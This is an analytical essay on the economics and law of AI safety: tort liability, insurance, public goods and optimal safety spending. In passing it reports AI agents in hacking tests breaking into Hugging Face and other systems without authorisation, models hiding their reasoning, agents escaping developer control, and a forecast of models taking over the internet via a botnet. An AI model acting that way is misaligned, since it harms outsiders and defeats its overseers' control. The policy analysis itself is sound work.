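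If the same is true of AI, competition would harm safety most when it leaves developers short of money, and a profitable industry might be safer. OpenAI makes a version of this claim in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, saying that growth pays for continued investment in safety. But an airline that crashes a plane loses the plane, its passengers and much of its reputation. An AI developer can harm people who were never its customers and lose much less, so it has less reason than an airline to spend higher profits on safety. Rose also had three decades of accident and financial reports that the government required from every large airline. AI developers do not have to report what they spend on safety, so nobody could yet repeat her study for them.

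## Can liability make developers pay for harm to outsiders?

An outsider has no contract with an AI developer and no business to take elsewhere, but may be able to sue under tort law, which lets people sue for an injury even if they have never dealt with whoever caused it. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, gives car accidents and medical malpractice as examples. A successful claim makes the developer pay for the outsider's loss, which is why the threat of a lawsuit was enough to get the $20m safeguard built in the hypothetical example.

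### Negligence and strict liability

Most tort claims in the United States depend on negligence, so the victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Courts often ask whether the defendant skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under strict liability, the defendant pays no matter how careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to a few activities that remain dangerous even when people take every precaution, such as blasting with dynamite.

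Negligence and strict liability both encourage a developer to add any safeguard that is worth its cost, but only strict liability makes it pay for the harm that remains. Suppose a developer gains $1m from each large test of its agents' hacking skills, and each test costs outsiders $1.5m on average even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, the developer takes the precautions, owes nothing and runs the test, because courts judge how carefully it acted and rarely consider whether it should have run fewer tests. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $1.5m, so it cancels the test. The economist Steven Shavell set out this difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

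In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that courts should treat advanced AI like dynamite and hold developers strictly liable, which means they pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. OpenAI's hacking tests led to at least four breaches, and the company took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the one at Hugging Face. Strict liability would also mean that judges and juries don't have to interpret new research to decide what reasonable care requires. But courts usually reserve it for uncommon activities, and using chatbots is now common, so Porcaro's argument is stronger for testing autonomous hacking agents than for AI in general.

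Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers a negligence rule, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that risky activities bring to other people. If each test in the example also saved software companies $2m by exposing flaws in their products, cancelling it would be a mistake, but strict liability would encourage it. Choi and colleagues use similar reasoning to find that full liability can make a firm too cautious.

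Negligence law can also discourage a race to the bottom. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that US courts judge developers by what is reasonable, which may be stricter than common practice. Even a voluntary standard, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, could therefore count against a developer that ignored it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them. Similarly, a developer that skipped a cheap test could not excuse itself just by showing that its rivals had skipped it too.

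The victim still has to prove what the developer did wrong, and the developer holds most of the evidence. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his research, lists this as one of two main weaknesses in current law. The other is that courts can rarely award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss.

### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared these two ways of controlling accidents. He asked who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

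Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it works best when the firm knows more than a regulator. Developers have their own test results and records of how people use their models, which favours liability. Developers' information advantage is smaller for catastrophes that have never happened, and a regulator that collected incident reports from every developer might notice patterns that no single developer could see.

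Because a firm cannot lose more than it owns, it will spend too little on preventing harms that could exceed its assets. This is called the judgment-proof problem, and it is severe for frontier AI. A regulator that requires precautions in advance may do better than liability in such cases.

A firm that expects to pay for only half the harm it causes will act as if the harm were half as large. Victims may fail to sue because they don't know that a model was involved, or because each lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Even successful claims can come too late to influence a developer. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus recalls telling a Senate hearing in 2023 that litigation can take a decade or more. By then the developer would have replaced the model many times.

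Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation because courts act only after harm has occurred, while regulators have to supervise even careful firms. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so inspecting them all would cost little compared with the possible harm.

Whether liability can make developers pay depends on the harm. If an agent deletes one company's files, the victim can probably identify the developer, and the developer can pay. If a model helps a terrorist start a pandemic, the victims may not be able to identify the developer, and the developer may not be able to pay. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), finds that either liability or regulation can be the better method, but that using both is generally best. Marcus also favors using both, citing aviation as an example. He was answering the investors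 David Sacks and Joe Lonsdale, who in September 2026 promoted liability as an argument against regulating AI.

### An $800bn firm and a $5tn harm

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example of the judgment-proof problem from Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Ball imagined a criminal using one of Anthropic's models for a cyberattack that does $5tn of damage. He valued Anthropic at $800bn, so a judgment for the full amount would be several times the company's value and would bankrupt it. He concluded that a company has "little incentive" to prevent such a harm if doing so is costly now.

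Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly probability of that attack from 0.10 percent to 0.05 percent. Society would save 0.05 percent of $5tn, or $2.5bn a year on average. The firm can lose only $800bn, so it would save $0.4bn a year. If the safeguard costs $1bn a year, it is well worth having for society, but a firm that considers only its own losses will not add it.

The gap depends on the size of the harm. The table applies the same safeguard to other disasters, using estimates from Lawfare, a legal publication, of the damage from Hurricane Katrina and the cost of COVID-19 to the United States.

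| Size of the harm | Society saves per year | The firm saves per year | Firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125bn (Hurricane Katrina) | $62.5m | $62.5m | 100% |
| $800bn | $400m | $400m | 100% |
| $5tn | $2.5bn | $400m | 16% |
| $16tn (COVID-19) | $8bn | $400m | 5% |

Liability could therefore work well even for a disaster on the scale of Katrina, if the victims can prove their case. But once the harm exceeds $800bn, any further harm costs the firm nothing more. The firm would save no money from a safeguard that cut the damage from $5tn to $1tn without making the attack less likely, even though it would save society $4bn a year on average.

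Baker replies that Ball understates the incentive. He assumes that a firm valued at $800bn would be bankrupt after losing $400bn, because much of its value is goodwill. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $5tn harm, the expected loss is $500m for society and $40m for the firm, so the firm has only 8 percent of the right incentive. But because the first few million dollars of safety spending usually prevent more harm than the next few, the firm in Baker's example still spends $13.3m, or 38 percent of the $35.2m it should spend. By his formula, the remaining expected harm is 12.5 times what it would be if the firm spent the right amount.

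These calculations assume that a firm has only money to lose. Its executives might also fear prison, disgrace or dying in the catastrophe, and would then take more care than the calculations suggest. But executives whose pay depends on this year's results may ignore a 0.10 percent chance of ruin.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposed scheme in which the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest if a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay. It is based on the associations that US insurers fund to pay the customers of insurers that fail. With five developers worth $800bn each, the other four would together save $1.6bn a year if the fifth added the safeguard, which would give them good reason to press for it. However, they would need to inspect a rival that guards its secrets, and a careless developer could bankrupt a careful one. Even the five developers'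 combined $4tn would not cover the harm in Ball's example.

### Damages for near misses

Weil would instead make developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. When a failure causes a small, compensable harm, the court would add punitive damages for the larger harm that the developer risked and could not have paid for.

Suppose the weakness that creates the 0.10 percent annual chance of a $5tn attack also causes a minor break-in about once every ten years, with losses of $20m. The firm could pay $800bn after the big attack, leaving $4.2tn unpaid, or an expected $4.2bn a year. To collect that amount through the minor break-ins, courts would have to add $42bn in punitive damages to the $20m each time. A safeguard that halved both risks would save the firm $2.1bn a year in punitive damages on top of the original $0.4bn, restoring the full $2.5bn incentive. The firm could pay all the damages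 except those for the catastrophe itself.

A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and a small change in that estimate could change the damages by billions of dollars. Weil, writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, calls this a "formidable epistemic challenge" but notes that it is not unique to liability. A regulator deciding how much testing to require must also judge how likely such a disaster is.

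The US Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual loss. In the example, punitive damages are 2,100 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts could drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, but they cannot overrule the Supreme Court.

The scheme could also distort safety work. A developer would save $2.1bn a year by halving the number of minor break-ins, even if that did nothing to prevent the $5tn attack. It would also gain more from hiding them. Weil wants the damages to depend on how far preventing the small harm would also prevent the large one, which adds another uncertain estimate. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the data reported stolen was fairly harmless, according to Porcaro, consisting of answers to a hacking benchmark. Ordinary compensation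 for it might be small, while Weil's damages could be enormous or close to nothing, depending on what a jury thought the agents could have done next.

### Who would insure a frontier developer?

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for risk every year, before any harm occurred. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers would judge safety honestly because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. An insurer could charge a careful developer less, inspect its systems, or refuse to renew its policy until the developer fixed a fault.

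Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for their mistakes. A LawAI post on insurance weighs this objection against the distorted incentives that AI firms already have. A firm that would escape most of the cost of a catastrophe without insurance already has less reason to be careful, so insurance would reduce its care less, and a well-priced premium could make it more careful.

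But the policy has to cover harm that the firm could not pay for itself. Compulsory cover of $50bn would only replace part of the $800bn that the firm in Ball's example already stands to lose. The inspections might still be useful, and managers may notice a yearly bill more than a remote chance of bankruptcy, but harm above $800bn would still be uncovered. Aon, an insurance broker, put the total capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, at about $735bn in mid-2025. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning in its share prospectus that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

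Insurers have been moving away from covering AI risk. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted a broad exclusion for claims arising from AI, and in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that one developer, OpenAI, had arranged cover of up to $300m for new AI risks, or 0.006 percent of $5tn, although one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower.

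Insurers find it hard to price AI risks because they have little data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies this as the problem to solve first. For catastrophes, AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests copying a US terrorism insurance programme that describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate their losses. The exercise would help insurers estimate the size of a loss more than its probability, and they need both to set a premium.

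Investors could supply more capital through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest in ordinary years but lose value if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers pay a higher rate if they score worse on an independent index of safety practices. The index would work like a credit rating, so its publisher would need protection from the commercial pressure that may have weakened credit ratings.

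CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a public backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for nuclear accidents. US nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide about $16bn. Their liability is capped at that amount, and Congress decides how to handle any further losses. A similar limit for AI would help victims get paid sooner, but would weaken developers' incentive to prevent harm unless regulation compensated for the limit. Nuclear operators also need a licence and face constant federal inspection.

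### Proving that the developer caused the harm

Suppose a criminal uses a model to write malware that shuts down a hospital, and several patients die. To hold the developer liable, their families have to show that the attack would not have happened without the model. The developer can reply that the criminal would have got the same help elsewhere. Each comparable model that rivals release makes this reply more convincing, so carelessness across the industry could make each developer harder to sue.

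The developer can also argue that the criminal is responsible rather than the company. Courts often accept this defense, but not when the crime was exactly the danger the defendant should have guarded against. A developer whose own tests showed that its model could be used to attack hospitals would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable. This gives developers a reason to test less, because test results can be used against them in court. Treating a failure to test as negligence would reduce that incentive.

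An agent that acts without authorisation raises fewer of these difficulties, at least when the developer is running it. For example, no criminal acted as an intermediary between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Since January 2026, a California law has also stopped defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they took reasonable care.

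Responsibility is less clear when a customer runs the agent on a third company's computers. Porcaro suggests that strict liability might make the hosting company and the user each responsible for the whole loss, so the victim would not have to work out who was more to blame. The two could then divide the cost by contract.

Even a victim that can prove who was responsible may recover little, because US negligence law usually doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial losses. A company might therefore have to pay to investigate a break-in that damaged no property, unless it could bring another kind of claim.

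### What European and American law now cover

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. Models on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial update may bring them under the new one.

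In Europe, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not negligent and even if the victim did not buy the product. Victims have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, and can presume the defect or the link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. The patients' families in the hospital example might have a better chance under these rules, if they could persuade a court that a model that writes malware on request is defective.

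Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost data, but not for property or data used only for work. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A developer can avoid liability if it never put the product on the market or into service, and it might argue this about a model still in testing. It can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may abolish that defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI because developers often discover what a model can do only after release.

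The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped companies seeking compensation too, by making it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused an AI system to do harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore depend on the national laws of 27 countries.

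The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so victims mostly rely on state tort law. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. Some state bills would instead limit liability. Illinois' Senate Bill 3444 would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1bn of property damage. According to X-Risk Daily, a news digest, OpenAI supported the bill at first and later told lawmakers that it did not support the shield. Liability works best when a developer can pay for all the harm it causes, and the shield would have removed liability in many such cases, since a developer worth $800bn could pay for a $100bn disaster in full.

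### Does obeying the rules protect a developer?

In most US states, breaking a safety law is strong evidence of negligence, but obeying it does not prove that a firm was careful enough. Courts treat the law as a minimum unless Congress or a state legislature says otherwise. Under the EU directive, a court similarly presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, but compliance excuses the manufacturer only if the rule itself caused the defect.

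Ball (2025) proposes more protection for developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would license private bodies to certify developers that volunteer, and a certified developer could not be sued in tort when a customer misused its model. *Liability for Misuse of Models* sets out the conditions, which include yearly audits. A developer would lose its protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection would cover only misuse by others, so victims could still sue over an agent that escaped the developer's control.

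In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a reply to a later post by Ball, Stout (2026) doubts that such certifiers would stay independent, because the firms they assess would pay them. He would rather control access to the most dangerous capabilities, perhaps by checking customers' identities as banks do, and punish specific kinds of misuse. That could prevent some attacks without requiring a developer to pay for them afterwards, but it would do little about harm a model caused while its developer was testing it.

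Shavell argues for using liability and regulation together because a regulator sets one standard for firms whose risks differ, and liability gives the riskier firms a reason to exceed it. A legal shield for certified developers would weaken that reason. Suppose certification requires four weeks of testing, and one developer suspects that its new model needs eight. The threat of a lawsuit might lead it to test for the extra four weeks. If certification protects it from lawsuits, the extra testing only costs it sales, and the exception for gross negligence will help victims only if they can prove what the developer suspected.

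## Which part of AI safety is a public good?

If every AI developer took more care, billions of people would each be slightly safer. That protection is a public good, and markets supply too little of it. A court can order a developer to compensate a company if the developer's AI agents break into the company's computers, but it can do little for these billions of people because none of them has yet suffered a loss to sue over. A lot of safety work isn't a public good, however, and customers already pay for some of it.

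### Four kinds of safety

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal to hold AI training data in a public trust, calls the safety of AI systems a public good without qualification. A public good is non-rival, meaning that people can share it without using it up, and its supplier cannot exclude anyone, but these two properties do not always occur together. The economist Paul Samuelson, who is usually credited with bringing the idea into modern economics according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, defined a public good by non-rivalry alone.

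Suppose an insurance company wants a developer to stop the company's chatbot from quoting expired prices. The fix is useless to anyone else, and the developer can refuse to make it until the company pays. This safeguard is a private good, so the company can get it through a contract with the developer.

When a developer trains a coding agent to ignore malicious instructions in web pages, every customer gets the protection without reducing it for the others. The developer can restrict the agent to subscribers, but it cannot stop outsiders from benefiting too.

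Published safety research is also non-rival. If one developer finds a way to detect when a model is hiding its reasoning, any number of others can use the method. The developer can exclude them by keeping the method secret, but loses most of that power once it publishes. No one can be excluded from the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe, including people who refused to contribute and people who have never heard of AI.

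| Kind of safety | Can others share it without loss? | Can the developer exclude people who don't pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard for one customer | No | Yes |
| Secure design of a product | Yes | Partly |
| Safety research | Yes | Only by keeping it secret |
| Lower risk of catastrophe | Yes | No |

Even these categories are rough. In *Which Goods Should Be Public*, the economist James Buchanan preferred to place each good on two scales, one for how fully people can share its benefits and one for how many people share them. He thought early theory had tended to force every good into one of two types.

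Calling all AI safety a public good would lead a government to spend taxes on the insurance company's chatbot, which the company would have paid for anyway. It would also let a developer cite a large "safety" budget spent on what its customers wanted, while doing little to prevent catastrophe. The usual prediction that firms will leave the work to others does not follow for safety that customers will pay for. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* concedes that whether careful developers lose business depends on how consumers respond to safer products. Its own proposal, a public collection of data for making models safer, is much closer to a public good than AI safety as a whole.

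### Adding up everyone's benefit

*Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of economics lecture notes, uses the example of two people, Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. Both enjoy any extra space. They should therefore choose a flat just large enough that what Cecil would give up for a little more room, plus what Dorothy would give up, equals what the extra room costs. This is Samuelson's condition. For n people it is

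MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MB is the benefit each person gets from one more unit of the good and MC is the cost of that unit. Buchanan points out in *Pure and Impure Public Goods* that the condition also works for a private good. All but one of the numbers on the left are then zero, so the buyer's own benefit has to equal the cost, which is what a market would bring about anyway.

A market spends too little on a public good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that escaped AI agents threaten three developers equally. Money any developer spends on catching the agents protects all three, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If the developers spend x million dollars a year in total, another dollar is worth 30/x dollars to each of them.

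A firm acting alone will spend another dollar only if doing so saves it at least a dollar. Spending therefore stops when 30/x equals 1, at a total of $30m, or $10m each if the firms divide it evenly. At that point, another dollar would be worth $1 to each firm and $3 to the three together. Samuelson's condition for the three firms is 90/x = 1, which gives $90m. If outsiders also gain 210/x dollars from each extra dollar, the condition becomes 300/x = 1, and the right amount is $300m, ten times what the firms spend even when each judges its own interests correctly.

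More firms would not increase total safety spending. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian studies computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's effort, and finds that total effort stays the same as identical contributors join. Ten developers in the example would still spend $30m between them. If one developer had more to lose than the rest, and gained 40/x dollars from each extra dollar when total spending was $x million, it would spend $40m and the others would spend nothing.

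### The total, the best and the weakest contribution

The example assumes that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes only the smallest or the largest contribution matters. Varian illustrates this with a city's defences. The total matters if the builders share one wall and its strength depends on all their work. Only the smallest contribution matters if attackers will go for the wall's lowest point, and only the largest matters if there are several walls and the city relies on the highest.

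The value of safety research depends mostly on the best result anyone shares. If five developers look for a way to detect hidden reasoning and all publish, everyone will use the best method and the other four will add little. Preventing a dangerous release depends mostly on the developer with the weakest protections. A criminal who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will give it, however well the other developers have protected theirs.

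Neither comparison is exact. Research results often build on one another, so the total amount of research also matters. A careless release will not necessarily cause a disaster, so each additional careful developer still reduces the danger.

Hirshleifer found that people contribute too little in all three cases, but that the shortfall is worst when only the best contribution counts and mildest when only the weakest counts. Laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported these predictions. In AI safety, a developer can leave research to a rival and use the results, but it cannot rely on a rival to make up for a safeguard it lacks.

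That is only mildly reassuring about dangerous releases, because it works best when the contributors are alike. Suppose three developers care enough about a shared danger to test each model for eight, six and two weeks respectively. If only the shortest test matters, the first two gain nothing by testing for longer than two weeks, so everyone tests for two. If a fourth developer joined and would test for only one week, all four would test for one. Varian finds that when contributors' costs differ, such systems become less reliable as more people join. OpenAI and Meta use similar reasoning in their safety policies, which make allowance for what rivals have already released.

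### A different remedy for each

If only the best research result matters, a government does not need every developer to contribute. It can pay whoever is most likely to succeed and require them to publish. A rule that made all five developers spend the same amount might produce five versions of the same result. But nobody knows in advance who will succeed, so funding several attempts makes sense.

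*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that public grants are essential for exploratory safety research, because the work has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. It also suggests the less conventional method of requiring developers to insure themselves through a company they jointly own, which would in effect make them pay for safety research together.

Grants to the best researchers would do little to make the least careful release safer. That calls for a minimum standard for every developer, or help for those that cannot meet it. Varian finds that strict liability does not generally work in this case and that a negligence rule does. In his model, the contributors harm one another when the system fails. Under strict liability, a developer that expected full compensation for any failure would have no reason to take care, and one careless developer is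 enough to cause a failure. Under a negligence rule, a developer avoids paying damages only if it meets the court's standard. The objection to strict liability is much weaker when the victims are outsiders, because they usually have no precautions to take.

When safety depends on developers' total effort, as when they repair flaws in free software that they all use, Varian would have the developer with the lowest costs do all the work. A fine equal to everyone else's losses would give that developer the right incentive, if the authorities can identify it.

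The order in which developers act also matters. When safety depends on the weakest contribution, a careful developer that moves first and visibly can expect the others to match it, up to the level that the least concerned of them wants. When safety depends on the total of all contributions, a developer that moves first can instead commit to contributing nothing and leave the work to the others.

### How much should society spend?

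Samuelson's condition is hard to apply to a catastrophe because avoiding one has no market price. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) instead uses the value that US agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, about $10m. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

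Jones, an economist at Stanford, models a single representative person who divides income between consumption and reducing a risk of extinction from AI. The risk comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person gives up some consumption now for a better chance of living out the rest of their life. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

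Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10m is about 180 years of consumption for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

In the full model, spending becomes less effective as it grows. Jones' main case has a 1 percent risk if nobody spends anything. Half of that risk remains however much is spent, and spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The other cases change one assumption at a time.

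| Assumption | Best spending per year (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with assumptions drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and almost always zero in the rest. When Jones raised the maximum risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13 percent.

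Spending nothing is best when roughly

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger comes, and W is what society would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the main case these are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, W would be a tenth as large and the product would be 0.3. The first dollar would then cost more than it was worth. Making the spending five times less effective would also bring the product below 1.

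So the case for spending depends heavily on ξ, which nobody has data on. Jones assumes that ξ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.99, and the 8.1 percent average partly reflects that choice. If safety researchers could not usefully spend even a small fraction of such sums, the model would overstate the right budget. The model also takes AI development as given, so it can't be used to judge whether delay would be a cheaper way to reduce the risk.

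On the other hand, Jones's main case places no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future. Jones also counts only American lives and incomes, although the same research would protect people in every other country.

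The model has a single decision-maker, so it has no free riders. It calculates how much society as a whole should spend, but doesn't specify who should pay. Jones suggests a tax on specialised AI chips as one possible way to fund safety research.

### What governments spend

One percent of US GDP is more than $310bn a year, as Gilson (2026) notes in an article for Stanford's business school. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US agency for testing frontier models, received $10m in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Based on its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $10m in under an hour and a half. A bill before Congress in July 2026 would give CAISI $20m a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI would eventually need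 closer to $100m.

The United Kingdom spends far more on its AI Security Institute (AISI). The government's 2025 spending review gave AISI £240m, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money is part of a £2bn AI programme that runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine, so it averages £60m a year. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66m. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, though the funding gap is wider by Mint's figures.

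In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120m, along with £165m for defences against biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spent the £120m over the same four years, its average annual spending would rise to £90m. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also set aside £40m for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

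These budgets are not directly comparable with Jones' figure, because his total would include firms' own spending, which they do not publish, and because governments also fund safety research through universities and other agencies. But even if total US spending were a thousand times CAISI's budget, it would be $10bn, about a thirtieth of $310bn, which is 1 percent of GDP.

Little of the visible money goes to open research grants. In March 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launched a £5m fund at the British institute, according to its *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Each project can receive up to £200,000, so the fund can support at least 25. Small grants make sense for trying many ideas, but £200,000 would not pay for much experimentation on the largest models.

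Most of the institutes' work is testing, which helps prevent a dangerous release only if somebody acts on the results. Transformer reports that no US official or company has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and that in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Other developers cannot take warning from unpublished results, and customers cannot use them to choose a model. The British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers, but the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models have listed flaws it found.

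### Developers would die too

Some critics doubt that catastrophe is an externality. They argue that if AI killed everyone, it would kill the developers, their families and their investors too, so developers already have the strongest possible reason to be careful. A chemical company that pollutes a river, by contrast, can leave the damage to people downstream.

The objection is right that the developer has a reason to take care, but the developer still counts only a tiny share of the loss. Suppose the $800bn firm from the earlier liability example has 5,000 employees. If each life is valued at $10m, a catastrophe would cost the firm and its staff $850bn. At the same value, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3,400tn. The firm therefore counts about one four-thousandth of the loss, even if only American lives are included.

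Suppose that racing ahead would earn the firm $170bn and carry a 1 percent risk of extinction. The firm's expected loss from that risk is $8.5bn, so it races. It would stop for its own sake only if it thought the risk was above 20 percent. If it counted every American life, it would stop at any risk above about 1 in 20,000. This calculation leaves out what everyone else might gain from the AI, which could be a lot. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates.

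Competition further weakens a developer's incentive to invest in safety. In Gan's model, each of three developers considers only a third of the danger to the industry. Many disasters would also leave the developers unharmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the incentive is weakest when harm is spread widely, arrives late or is hard to trace, and harm far short of extinction can meet these conditions.

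The same critics' other explanation is that developers mostly don't know how dangerous their systems are. Nobody can reliably predict what wide use of AI will do over decades. If ignorance is the main problem, a tax on development could be far too high or too low, and a government would do better to pay for research into the risks.

Some evidence suggests that ignorance is not the whole explanation. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all warned of catastrophe, and their companies kept racing. In the example, learning that the risk was 5 percent rather than 1 percent would not change the firm's decision, because its expected loss would still be only $42.5bn. But mistaken beliefs could matter a lot. Jones told Gilson that a developer may race because it thinks it is safer than its rivals, and the developers cannot all be right about that. A firm that put the risk at 5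 percent when it was really 30 percent would stop once it learned the truth, even if its incentives stayed the same.

Better information would therefore help whichever explanation is right, but developers have too little reason to produce it. A developer that finds a new danger in its own model and publishes the finding also warns every rival that builds models the same way. The developer pays for the research and may have to delay a release, while its rivals get the warning free.

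## Can competing developers agree to slow down?

In Gan's race model, a developer that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. In 2026, employees of AI developers, and then some chief executives, began asking for a way to slow down together.

### From the employees' letter to the White House

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, the signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. They were asking more for the means to slow down than for an immediate slowdown.

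On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of models could behave. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he reached this forecast. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature because researchers could not learn much about the risks from the weaker models of the time.

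His plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies that might take part, gives an example of the second step. If a model could break into software on its own at a certain success rate, it would have to pass agreed alignment tests before its developer could train it further or deploy it. Developers could also limit the computing power used in a training run, or the use of AI to improve AI.

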